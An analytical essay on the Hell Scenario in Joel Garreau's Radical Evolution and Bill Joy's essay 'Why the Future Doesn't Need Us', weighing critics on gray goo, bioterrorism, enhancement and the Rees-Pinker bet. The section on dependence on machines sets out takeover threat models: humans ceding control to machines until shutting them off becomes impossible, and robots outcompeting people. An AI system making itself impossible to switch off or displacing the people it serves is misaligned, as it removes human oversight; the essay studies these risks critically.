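# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and the Hell Scenario in Joel Garreau's Radical Evolution

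## Garreau's book and its three futures

In the Hell Scenario, new technologies bring humanity to a catastrophic end within about 25 years. The scenario comes from *Radical Evolution* (2005), a book about how engineers were learning to alter human beings, by Joel Garreau, a reporter and editor at The Washington Post. Garreau describes three futures, which he calls Heaven, Hell and Prevail, and he picked a lead speaker for each. For Hell he chose Bill Joy, cofounder and former chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy warned that advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could threaten human survival, and he asked researchers to give up some lines of work.

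Garreau's earlier books, *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981) and *Edge City* (1991), dealt with how Americans live and settle. He was neither a scientist nor a technologist, and he came to technology through a puzzle about society. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the prologue to *Radical Evolution*, he recalls that in the late 1990s people were arguing over whether the spread of computing was the biggest thing since the printing press or since fire. Yet the news was dull, and he could find nothing in his own decade comparable to the changes that followed the railroad and the telegraph, which had given rise to the giant corporation and, in reaction, to Marxism. One explanation was that the upheaval would come later, as it had in the 1960s after the socially quiet 1950s, which had also been full of new machines. The other was that he had been watching the wrong thing, and that computers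 mattered less than what people would do once they could change their own bodies, minds and children.

Garreau wanted to reach readers with no interest in gadgets, so he told the story through people. Joy suited this better than a sceptic about technology would have. Nova (2005), in *Joel Garreau on human enhancements*, reproduces parts of a summary of a talk in which Garreau explained how he paired Joy with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Heaven's spokesman: Joy looks at the same information, agrees that change is exponential, and concludes that it could "all go the other way". Joy also had an insider's standing. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, credits him with pioneering work on operating systems and networking software, and he had cochaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology research.

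### Technology turned inward

*Radical Evolution* argues that people have begun to aim technology at their own minds, memories, metabolisms and offspring. For thousands of years, Garreau writes, they aimed it at their surroundings, using fire and clothes against the cold, farming for food, and antibiotics against microbes. He divides his thesis into three hypotheses: that people are living through exponential change, that this change is unprecedented in human history, and that it is transforming human nature.

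Many of his examples come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency whose network grew into the internet. In *Be All You Can Be*, Garreau describes a DARPA-funded experiment at Duke University with an owl monkey named Belle. Researchers placed probes thinner than sewing thread beside individual neurons in her motor cortex, which plans movements. After Belle had learned to play a simple game with a joystick, the researchers disconnected it, and she kept playing with her thoughts alone. As she played, two robotic arms, one of them 600 miles away at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, copied the motions her own arm would have made. Other DARPA projects aimed to let soldiers sprint for 15 minutes on one breath, or to replace a damaged brain circuit with a chip. Garreau says that some of these projects will fail.

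Michael Goldblatt, who was in charge of this work, had a daughter with cerebral palsy and hoped that technology developed from the research with Belle might help her walk. Garreau asked him whether the potential for evil should limit what scientists try. Goldblatt thought that nobody should stop merely because they could imagine things going wrong. Joy had asked for nearly the opposite, though his own company, Sun Microsystems, was among those that DARPA had helped to foster.

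### The GRIN technologies and The Curve

Garreau groups the technologies he discusses under the name GRIN, for genetic, robotic, information and nano processes. Nano processes manipulate matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He considers the four together because each helps advance the others. Combining nanotechnology with robotics, for instance, might yield robots the size of blood cells that search the body for disease.

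Garreau calls the exponential growth in their power the Curve. He models it on Moore's Law, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, who noticed in 1965 that the complexity of computer chips was doubling about every year. Thompson (2007), in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, quotes the version Garreau uses, in which the power of information technology doubles every 18 months "for as far as the eye can see". At that rate, it would double ten times in 15 years, a factor of 1,024, and almost 17 times in the 25 years of the Hell Scenario, a factor of about 100,000.

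The arithmetic is less exact outside computing. Garreau repeats a claim that the last 20 years are a guide to only the next eight, and adds that "by the same arithmetic" the last 50 are a guide to the next 14. These figures don't fit a single exponential. If the pace of change doubles at a fixed interval, and a "guide" means an equal amount of change, the first figure implies an interval of about ten years and the second an interval of about fifteen. Garreau offers both as other people's guesses, and the book's argument doesn't depend on them. Still, they show how hard it is to say exactly what is doubling when the subject isn't chips.

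James Bradley, a biologist at Auburn University, made a broader version of this objection in the religion-and-science journal *Zygon*. In *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, Bradley (2007) accepts that information technology had doubled on schedule for decades. But he argues that there was no objective data for such growth in other fields, though Garreau seemed to believe in it for all four GRIN technologies. Even in computing, Bradley thought, the laws of physics might end the doubling. Garreau does have one striking example from genetics. In 1985 people expected that decoding the human genome would take until 2010 or 2020, but scientists finished in 2001 at a fraction of the estimated price. However, one project finishing early does not establish a pattern of repeated doubling.

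Bradley also complained that Garreau had interviewed few people who do "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for everyday research within an accepted framework. Bench scientists know how much time and money even a modest discovery takes, and how long clinical trials and federal approval take after that. Bradley suspected that if the book had included them, its readers would have come away expecting slow and barely perceptible change. He added that the popular picture of genes as a blueprint or a computer program leads people to expect too much too soon, because it leaves out how genes interact with proteins, cells and their environment.

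Bradley's objection seems mostly right. Garreau did talk to trained scientists at DARPA, including Alan Rudolph, who oversaw the monkey research and had a doctorate in cell biology and 15 patents. But Rudolph's job was to fund long shots, and an agency that prides itself on attempting the nearly impossible is a poor place to learn how long research usually takes. The objection counts more heavily against Heaven's timetable than against Hell's, where its effect is less clear. The clinical trials and regulators that slow down a medicine would not slow down someone who wanted to release a pathogen, although the laboratory work might still be hard.

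### Scenarios as a method

Doubts about The Curve would invalidate a forecast, but Garreau says he is not making one. He uses "scenario" to mean a plausible story about the future that helps people identify their assumptions. The technique owes much of its popularity to planners from the oil company Shell. Two Shell alumni, Peter Schwartz and Napier Collyns, later cofounded the Global Business Network, which strategy+business calls a central source of scenario practice. The network published the summary of Garreau's talk.

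Garreau also borrowed the planners' vocabulary. Predetermined elements are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. Critical uncertainties are open questions whose answers determine which scenario occurs. One example Garreau gives in *Prevail* is whether The Curve will keep accelerating smoothly or will slow, reverse or stop. Early warning signs are events that would show which scenario had begun. One sign of Heaven is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Garreau had interviewed for the book, mentions in his Scientific American review, *The Future of Humankind*. The phrase refers to a moment when machines more intelligent than people begin to improve themselves faster than anyone can comprehend.

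The most important part of the method for judging Hell is the embedded assumption, an unproved premise that people may not notice they hold. Garreau takes the remark "Oh, that can't happen" in a scenario exercise as a sure sign of one. He thinks Heaven and Hell both assume that a person with enough logic, rationality and empiricism can reliably project human destiny. He does not say that this is false. An embedded assumption can be correct, and finding it lets people ask why they believe it and what they would do if it failed.

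Garreau also warns against assigning probabilities to scenarios and then ignoring the unlikely ones, since improbable events with large effects, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor, are the ones that catch people unprepared. He writes that it would be unfortunate to lie dying among millions of others and wish one had paid more attention to Bill Joy. This is a sound reason to read the Hell chapter, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to give up to avoid Hell, because that decision requires at least a rough idea of the odds.

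### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

In the Heaven Scenario, something far greater than humanity replaces it within two generations. Kurzweil, who invented the flatbed scanner and a machine that reads text aloud, expects technology to overcome disease, pain, forgetfulness and possibly death. In his view, anyone who can live well for another 20 years may be effectively immortal. These benefits arrive more or less by themselves while people watch.

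The Hell Scenario follows the same Curve to the opposite outcome. In Nova's excerpts, Joy fears that the new powers will reach people deranged enough to use them for mass harm. Garreau puts the catastrophe in "the next 25 years or so", which from 2005 means about 2030. In the talk, he gave the range as 20 to 25 years. He described an optimistic version, in which humans wipe out their own species, and a pessimistic one, in which they also wipe out all other life on Earth.

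Garreau associates the Prevail Scenario with Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who named virtual reality. Lanier accepts that technology may follow a smooth curve but denies that human history will, because people make uneven, unplanned but effective choices about what to do with their inventions. Garreau describes the three men's thinking as a triangle, with Lanier apart from the other two rather than midway between them, questioning the belief that technology determines human affairs. Garreau says he tries to report the scenarios without advocating any. Thompson thinks Garreau favours Prevail, and he partly concedes this, writing that if his interest in Prevail marks him as an optimist, "so be it".

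The Hell scenario's early warning sign, as Scientific American quotes it, is that "almost unimaginably bad things are happening", with the damage "destroying large chunks of the human race or the biosphere" at a growing rate. This is oddly late for a warning, because the catastrophe would already be under way. People could notice Heaven's sign, a change in vocabulary, years ahead. Since Hell's harm is supposed to accelerate, people might have some time to plan between the first disaster and the last, but not much.

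In Scientific American, Bostrom complains mainly that the scenarios are "not very carefully delineated", so a reader cannot tell whether each is a separate possibility. Besides the three futures, he finds a Curve Scenario, in which exponential progress in computing spills over into neighbouring fields, and a Singularity Scenario, in which that progress produces greater-than-human intelligence before 2030. Either could lead to Heaven or Hell, so neither is an alternative to them. Garreau has a fair answer to this part of the complaint. He offers his scenarios as stories rather than rival predictions, so they may overlap, and he expects the real future to combine several of them, as it usually does.

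The answer doesn't address the other half of the complaint, that the Hell chapter conflates different fears. Joy worries about direct threats to survival, such as bioterrorism. Others in the chapter worry that the pursuit of technological mastery will wear away human dignity, which could happen without anyone dying. A society would watch for these two dangers in different places and would probably need different remedies. A scenario meant to reveal hidden assumptions also has to be definite enough for readers to agree on what it assumes, and Garreau's reviewers did not agree. In the same issue of *Zygon*, Thompson summarised Hell as the destruction of the human species within a quarter of a century, while Bradley's abstract described it as the loss of "our identity as a biological entity" and perhaps the end of liberal democracy. Garreau defines it in his prologue as humanity's catastrophic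 end, which supports Thompson's reading and makes Joy the speaker who fits the scenario best.

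## Joy's argument that new technologies could end humanity

Joy wrote his warning partly as a memoir, and he took several steps of the argument from other people. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, after he and Kurzweil had both spoken at the Telecosm technology conference. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

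Searle's answer doesn't address the danger that Joy went on to describe, because a machine that isn't conscious could still compete with people or copy itself without limit. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, who had a record of building what he imagined, was telling him they were close. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

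### Dependence on machines

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most supposes that machines can do everything better than people. Either the machines then make their own decisions or some people keep control of them. In the first case, people hand over power without meaning to, by letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually society becomes too complex for humans to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second case, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A gentler one might lower the birth rate until the others died out, or keep them fed, busy and engineered to be content, like domestic animals.

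Readers learn only after turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote this passage. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy calls the attacks murderous and "criminally insane", and he felt he could easily have been the next target. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage, and he didn't think calling Kaczynski a Luddite was enough to dismiss it.

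Joy took Kaczynski's passage seriously because it describes unintended consequences, a familiar problem in engineering. His examples are the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT against malarial mosquitoes, which produced resistant mosquitoes. Joy argues that when a system has many interacting parts, the effects of any change are hard to predict. These examples show unintended harm, but not the irreversible kind Kaczynski describes, since doctors who notice resistance can still prescribe differently. Kaczynski's first case also stops short of extinction. He declines to guess what the machines would do, and says only that humanity would be at their mercy.

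Joy found an argument for how robots could drive humans extinct in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec argues that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, he writes, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Robots in a completely free market would do the same to people, and could do so without violence. As robotic industries competed for matter, energy and space, prices would rise until humans could no longer afford to live.

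Moravec adds that real markets are not completely free. Governments could tax the robots' output and use the money to support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. On his account, people are squeezed out only if governments stop doing this or lose the power to do it. They could lose that power in Kaczynski's first case, where a government that relied on machines for its decisions might not be able to tax them.

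Joy also consulted Danny Hillis, who had cofounded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis told him that humans and robots would merge gradually and that people would get used to it. This did not reassure Joy, who thought that a person downloaded into a machine would probably not be human in any sense that people now understand. He feared that humanity could be lost even if no one died, so the ambiguity that Garreau's reviewers found in the Hell chapter was already in Joy's essay.

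### Weapons that need mainly knowledge

Robots were still decades away, but Joy thought a single angry person might do enormous harm with biology. He remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his mind after the murder of his family and spreads a contagious disease in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy writes. Kaczynski appears in the essay both as the author of an argument about machines and as an example of the kind of person Joy feared would use genetics as a weapon.

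The weapons of the 20th century were largely out of individuals' reach. Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. Biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. Governments did most of this work in their own laboratories. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and companies were already developing them for sale. Individuals or small groups could then cause mass harm with knowledge alone, which he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

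Joy applies this to all three technologies, but it fits genetics best, because a living organism already contains the machinery for copying itself. Even there, "knowledge" has to include laboratory skill, which a person can't download. In nanotechnology, nobody had the necessary knowledge yet. Joy's timetable for intelligent robots depended on an enormous increase in computing power, which is a material requirement, though he expected it to become cheap.

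### Self-replication and gray goo

Joy argued that one person's act could threaten everybody because the new technologies can self-replicate. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, one robot can become many. In computer networking, where Joy had spent much of the previous 25 years, runaway copying might at worst take down a network, but self-copying organisms, robots and nanoscale machines would do damage in the physical world. In genetics, the danger was a White Plague, released by an army, by a terrorist or by accident. In robotics, Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed it was "only a small step to a robot species".

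The danger Joy sees in nanotechnology is "gray goo", runaway replicators that destroy the living world. The name and the idea come from Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom. Joy quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, at least if people made no preparation.

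Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and mostly remembered the hopeful parts. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. This was a big jump, because a circuit made of molecules doesn't collect materials or build anything, let alone a copy of itself.

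Molecular electronics changed Joy's forecast for computing. He had expected Moore's Law to run into physical limits around 2010, but now he thought it could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He doesn't state a doubling time, but the 18 months that Garreau uses produces his figure, since 30 years contain 20 such periods and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

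The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant for three decades while engineers replace the underlying technology. If computing power doubled every two years instead, the increase by 2030 would be about 33,000-fold. If doubling had stopped in 2010, as Joy once expected, it would be about a hundredfold. The calculation also measures computing power, not intelligence. Joy thought a millionfold increase would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind, yet he also wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile and so clearly unable to think.

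Joy doesn't repeat Drexler's calculation of how quickly replicators could multiply. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagines a replicator made of a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes under good conditions. Because each copy also makes copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 68.7 billion (2³⁶). In less than a day the replicators would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth.

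If their atoms were mostly carbon, those 68 billion machines would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. The frightening weights come later, when it is also hardest to assume that every copy works, none slows down, and all have a steady supply of energy and raw material. Drexler acknowledged that the bottle of chemicals in which his replicator floats would have "run dry long before" it could produce a mass greater than that of the planets.

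Replicators loose in the environment would have more to feed on than those in a bottle, but they would still face limits. In the month Joy's essay appeared, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas listed several in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000): how fast replicators could travel, the energy and chemical elements they would need, the heat they would give off, and the resistance of living ecosystems. He considered people's readiness to stop the replicators the most important limit. These limits restrict how quickly gray goo could spread, but they do not show that it could never start.

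Drexler (2004) came to regret the name "gray goo", writing in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that if he could go back he would choose a "less appealingly alliterative term". He and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had argued that the simplest and most efficient way to manufacture things from molecules would not involve self-replicating machines. Drexler now pictured a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet. He called gray goo "an obsolete distraction" because nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required. But he said that no physical law forbids runaway replication, and he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks.

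This undercuts Joy's claim that a simple laboratory accident could produce gray goo, because laboratories would have no reason to keep anything so dangerous. It is less reassuring about someone who wants to cause destruction and therefore does have a reason. But that person would have to solve a harder engineering problem than industry needs to solve, so knowledge alone would be far from enough. Drexler thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use powerful technologies as they competed for wealth and strategic advantage.

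### The atomic scientists and the odds of extinction

Joy also worries about competition, and he uses the atomic bomb to show how hard it is to stop. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the work at Los Alamos, driven by the fear that Hitler might get the bomb first. Germany's surrender removed that reason, and some physicists thought the work should perhaps end. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be formed, should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy finds this argument a bit strange and thinks the work more likely continued out of momentum, because the first test was so near.

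The physicists went ahead with that test even though an early calculation by Edward Teller had raised the worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller said he later dismissed the danger entirely. After Hiroshima, many of the scientists felt that the United States should on no account drop another bomb, but it bombed Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs.

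Joy argues that intelligent people can see a danger clearly and carry on anyway. The history of the Manhattan Project supports him, since the project outlived its original purpose. That history is weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop GNR research, because the Manhattan Project had one employer and a president could have ended it with an order. Joy concedes this difference but thinks it makes matters worse, because companies around the world now do the work for profit.

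Joy relies on estimates of the risk from Kurzweil and the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which means the chance of failure could be almost one half, and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy notes that neither estimate includes horrible outcomes short of extinction.

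Joy doesn't attach a time span to either number, which makes them hard to use. A 30 per cent risk spread evenly over 500 years is about 0.07 per cent a year, while over 30 years it is about 1.2 per cent a year. Only something like the second figure would support a catastrophe on the Hell Scenario's schedule. In a footnote, Joy adds that Leslie's estimate rises substantially for anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. That argument, which doesn't depend on nanotechnology, is that people should be reluctant to believe they are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, and so have some reason to expect a shorter future.

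### Brown and Duguid's reply

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, published on April 13, 2000, Xerox chief scientist John Seely Brown and Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid say that Joy sees the technology clearly but leaves out the governments, courts, markets, professional networks and protest movements that redirect it. In the 1950s, futurists expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but environmentalists, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours of reactors slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified crops looked just as unstoppable barely a year before Joy's essay, until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

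In *Don't Count Society Out*, the longer version they published the next year, Brown and Duguid (2001) recall that as late as 1974 experts predicted the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. It had around 100. They also describe StarLink, a genetically modified corn that earned its maker less than $1 million in licensing, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing the company hundreds of millions.

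These are good examples of how the public can stop a product, but a person making a plague in secret doesn't depend on customers. The nuclear example also depends on the technology chosen, because the household reactor never arrived but the hydrogen bomb was built despite scientists' warnings and attempts at international control. Brown and Duguid mention nuclear weapons treaties, but their argument works much better for power stations than for weapons.

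Brown and Duguid are more convincing about self-replication. They argue that nothing copies itself in isolation and that people can change the surroundings on which copying depends. They cite Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had worked with them at Xerox, to support the claim that artificial replicators function only in carefully controlled environments. The first such machines would be weak, and people could control them by controlling what the machines need. Societies have long fought disease in a similar way, by washing hands, adopting sanitary codes and tracking infections.

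Brown and Duguid add that a virus that is too efficient kills its host and so destroys its own means of reproducing. An engineered disease could still kill a great many people without sustaining itself for centuries. But killing everyone is far harder, and Brown and Duguid, who say futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", are right that Joy moves too quickly from mass death to extinction.

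Brown and Duguid's main historical parallel is Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply. They say his reasoning implied that by 2000 population would grow 256-fold and food production ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food kept pace. In their first reply, they say that Malthus helped prevent the future he predicted by raising the alarm. In the second, they credit rising farm productivity and a move to cities, where people wanted smaller families, and trace neither to Malthus. They say he did provide a justification for the repressive Poor Laws. The second account is more persuasive. It weakens their hope that Joy's warning would help prevent what it predicts, but supports their point that people who exaggerate a threat can do harm.

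The reply's claims about robots have aged worst. Brown and Duguid wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that chatty conversation was well beyond them. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five.

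Only part of Joy's argument survives criticism, but that part is still serious. A small group might use biological engineering to kill on a huge scale, and neither boycotts nor Drexler's desktop factory would prevent it. Joy's argument about dependence on machines also survives, because Brown and Duguid answered it mostly by doubting that machines would become capable enough. His case for accidental gray goo does not survive. He also doesn't show how any of these dangers would kill everyone, rather than very many people.

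By late 2026 the three technologies had progressed unevenly. Machines could learn from examples, hold fluent conversations and write software, so Brown and Duguid's doubts were no longer a strong answer to Joy's worry about machine intelligence. Joy had expected the technologies to need no large facilities, but training the most capable systems took enormous data centres. Anyone who obtained a finished model's files could still copy them, however. Nobody had built a nanoreplicator that could survive in the open, and the 20 years that Joy allowed for assemblers had run out in 2020. Biological engineering had become much cheaper since 2000, so someone trying to make a White Plague would have needed less money, though not necessarily less skill.

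## The Hell chapter's portrait of Joy and its other voices

Garreau reported Joy's warning in The Washington Post on March 12, 2000, two days before *Wired* was due to put the essay online. His story, *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, was news largely because the warning came from Joy. Garreau described him as a man who had invented much of the technology he now feared. "Nobody is more phlegmatic than Bill," the internet pioneer Stewart Brand told Garreau. "He is the adult in the room."

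Joy is a sadder figure in the Hell chapter. Thompson notes that he appears there as "the Edison of the Internet", a nickname from Fortune magazine. By then Joy had left Sun and put his planned book on hold. "Overall his affect was markedly flat," Garreau writes, a line Bostrom quotes in Scientific American. In the Prevail chapter, Garreau writes that Kurzweil "worships the power of ideas to resolve all problems", while "Joy in his lonely fashion engages death".

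The nickname presents Joy as an authority, and the flatness makes him seem sincere, since a man who looks this unhappy is probably not enjoying the attention. But the same details allow a reader to attribute the warning to low spirits. In 2000 Garreau had offered Joy's calm as a reason to trust him, but in the book it looks more like a sign of damage.

Other interviewers met a livelier man. Fortune's Brent Schlender talked with Joy for three hours the day after he resigned from Sun in 2003, and wrote that Joy's musings "tumbled forth" on subjects from scanning old photos to Orson Welles. Joy wanted to build an internet less prone to viruses. He compared identical software on every machine to a species with little genetic diversity, which one pathogen can wipe out. He suggested that if programmers wrote two versions of each of a program's 20 modules, they could combine them in many ways (2²⁰,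 or about a million) and test which worked best.

Joy also had a practical reason for holding back his book. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed. The second offered remedies, but he wasn't satisfied with them. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he said. He hadn't given up on finding remedies. In 2006, Huang reports, Joy's venture-capital firm announced a $200 million initiative to pay for defences against pandemics and biological attack.

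Joy's mood doesn't affect whether a small group could make a plague. It might matter where he relies on judgement, as he did in expecting assemblers within 20 years, because a gloomy person may lean towards disaster. But beliefs can also make a person gloomy. Lanier makes a more useful complaint in *Prevail*, where he calls Kurzweil and Joy "severe exaggerators and overstaters" who notice only the evidence that fits. Readers can check this against what Joy wrote, and it is a fair criticism of his leap from mass death to extinction. Kurzweil is cheerful, though, so gloom can't explain the exaggeration Lanier sees in both men.

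Joy's critics also used his persona. Virginia Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, called him a "techno-celebrity" and his essay a "childish manifesto". Joy had told Garreau that he meant his warning to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Postrel's better point, made in *Reason*, was that Einstein had not advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb or end research in atomic physics. She was right, and the comparison uses Einstein's authority to support nearly the opposite advice.

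Garreau's dates changed too. In his 2000 story, Joy suggests that "something like extinction" could come within two generations. The book allows two generations for Heaven but only about 25 years for Hell. Joy's essay partly supports the shorter period, but only as an estimate of when the dangerous technologies might exist.

### Martin Rees and the wager

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, is the closest to Joy among the chapter's other voices. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave present civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. If the danger were the same every year, an even chance of failure over a century would mean about a 16 per cent chance over 25 years. That is a terrible risk, but a catastrophe on the Hell Scenario's schedule would be unlikely. Civilisation could also collapse and still leave many people alive.

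Rees also made the narrower prediction that one act of bioterrorism or one laboratory error would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against it in 2017, with the winnings going to charity. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose. The two describe the wager in their New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021).

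Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He added that a lone genius rarely succeeds, and that accidents, incompetence, defectors and surveillance tend to ruin complicated plots. Rees answered that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. He compared biological risk to finance, where a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains.

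Pinker's multiplication is sound, but the fraction of people with the ability can change, and Joy argued that technology would increase it. Rees and Pinker give the example of a team in Edmonton, which reported in 2018 that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus. This implied that someone could make smallpox too. Still, the team were trained scientists working in a laboratory.

Covid-19 killed far more people than the bet required, but Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics. When it came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once to wait, because they couldn't rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In June 2021 they wrote that they might never be able to settle the bet, given the scientific uncertainty and the secrecy of the Chinese authorities.

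Even a clear win for Rees would have been weak evidence for the Hell scenario. A million casualties is about one in every 7,800 people alive in 2020, and a laboratory accident would not have confirmed Joy's fear of a malicious individual. The bet shows how hard it can be to learn from a biological disaster, since two careful people who had agreed on terms in advance still couldn't tell who had won.

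### Fukuyama and political equality

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries about technologies that work as intended. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could alter. According to Bradley, Fukuyama thinks methods such as cloning, age retardation and genetic enhancement endanger liberal democracy.

In his prologue, Garreau imagines a law student who comes home for the holidays and tries to describe her classmates. They devour books in minutes, go a week without sleep and share thoughts without speaking. They call themselves "Enhanced", and they call her a "Natural" because she could have joined them but chose not to. People who could never afford enhancement are "The Rest". In her holiday paper, she asks whether a Natural can give informed consent to a relationship with an Enhanced, even for a date, if she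 can't understand how his mind works. The law she is studying assumes that the two have a common nature.

*The Rhetoric of Extinction* (Rubin, 2006), a review of four books on human enhancement, describes a possible answer. James Hughes, the executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, would base citizenship on being a person rather than on being human. This has some appeal, since citizens already differ greatly in intelligence and strength and still have one vote each. But Hughes admits that "personhood" is vague, and the Enhanced would have to keep accepting it after they no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

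Another of Rubin's authors, Ramez Naam, expects the market to reduce the inequality by lowering prices, as it did with laser eye surgery. Rubin replies that people won't wait patiently for a lower price when the treatment prolongs life. Rubin's argument is stronger, though it may not be tested for a long time. Rees and Pinker thought in 2021 that genetic enhancement was still remote. Raising a child's intelligence might mean inserting a few thousand genes, each with a tiny effect and perhaps some added risk of epilepsy or brain cancer.

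### Kass and McKibben on dignity and meaning

In the chapter, the worry about human dignity comes mainly from Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, he argued that deep disgust can express moral knowledge that people struggle to put into words. Rees and Pinker give reasons to distrust disgust. People once recoiled from vaccination, blood transfusions, anaesthesia, organ transplants and in vitro fertilisation, all of which most people now accept.

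That record doesn't prove that disgust is always wrong, but it means Kass needs another reason. Rubin supplies one by observing that advocates of enhancement like to begin with sick and disabled people, which presupposes a normal state of health. If that norm is a reason to treat someone, it could also be a reason to stop once the person is well. But medicine already goes past the norm. A vaccine gives a healthy child resistance that she could otherwise get only by falling ill, and few people think this lessens her dignity.

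The environmental writer Bill McKibben makes a more concrete case in *Enough* (2003). He writes about running a marathon, and asks what the effort would mean to a runner whose parents had chosen her genes for endurance, since she couldn't tell how much of the achievement was her own. McKibben accepts medicine that treats people who already exist, but opposes engineering children before birth. He also thinks people in rich countries already have enough. A sceptic could answer that runners already inherit endurance they didn't choose, and McKibben's best reply is that no one designed them to run.

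Lanier, the spokesman for Prevail, also fears for human dignity, though enhancement doesn't particularly worry him. He thinks people are already diminishing themselves to suit computers, for instance when they arrange their finances to score well with a simplistic credit-rating program. He calls this "a slow suicide through nerdification". So a reader could share much of Kass's concern and still reject the Hell Scenario.

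The chapter also attacks Heaven directly. According to Thompson, it presents Heaven as a selfish vision centred on individuals who escape disease and death, usually the "men in their 50s" who thought it up. Kurzweil was 57 when the book came out. Self-interest is a reasonable cause for suspicion when a man forecasts immortality within his own lifetime, but it is a poor argument against the medicine. A cure developed for selfish reasons could still save other people, and Rees and Pinker cite an estimate that the world loses 1.65 billion years of potential life to premature death every year.

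### Frankenstein

Bostrom drily ends his list of the chapter's "fellows" with Frankenstein. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it. When the creature asks for a mate, Victor starts to make one, then destroys her because he fears the pair might have children who would threaten the human species. Shelley had imagined Joy's fear of self-replication, and something like his remedy, nearly two centuries earlier.

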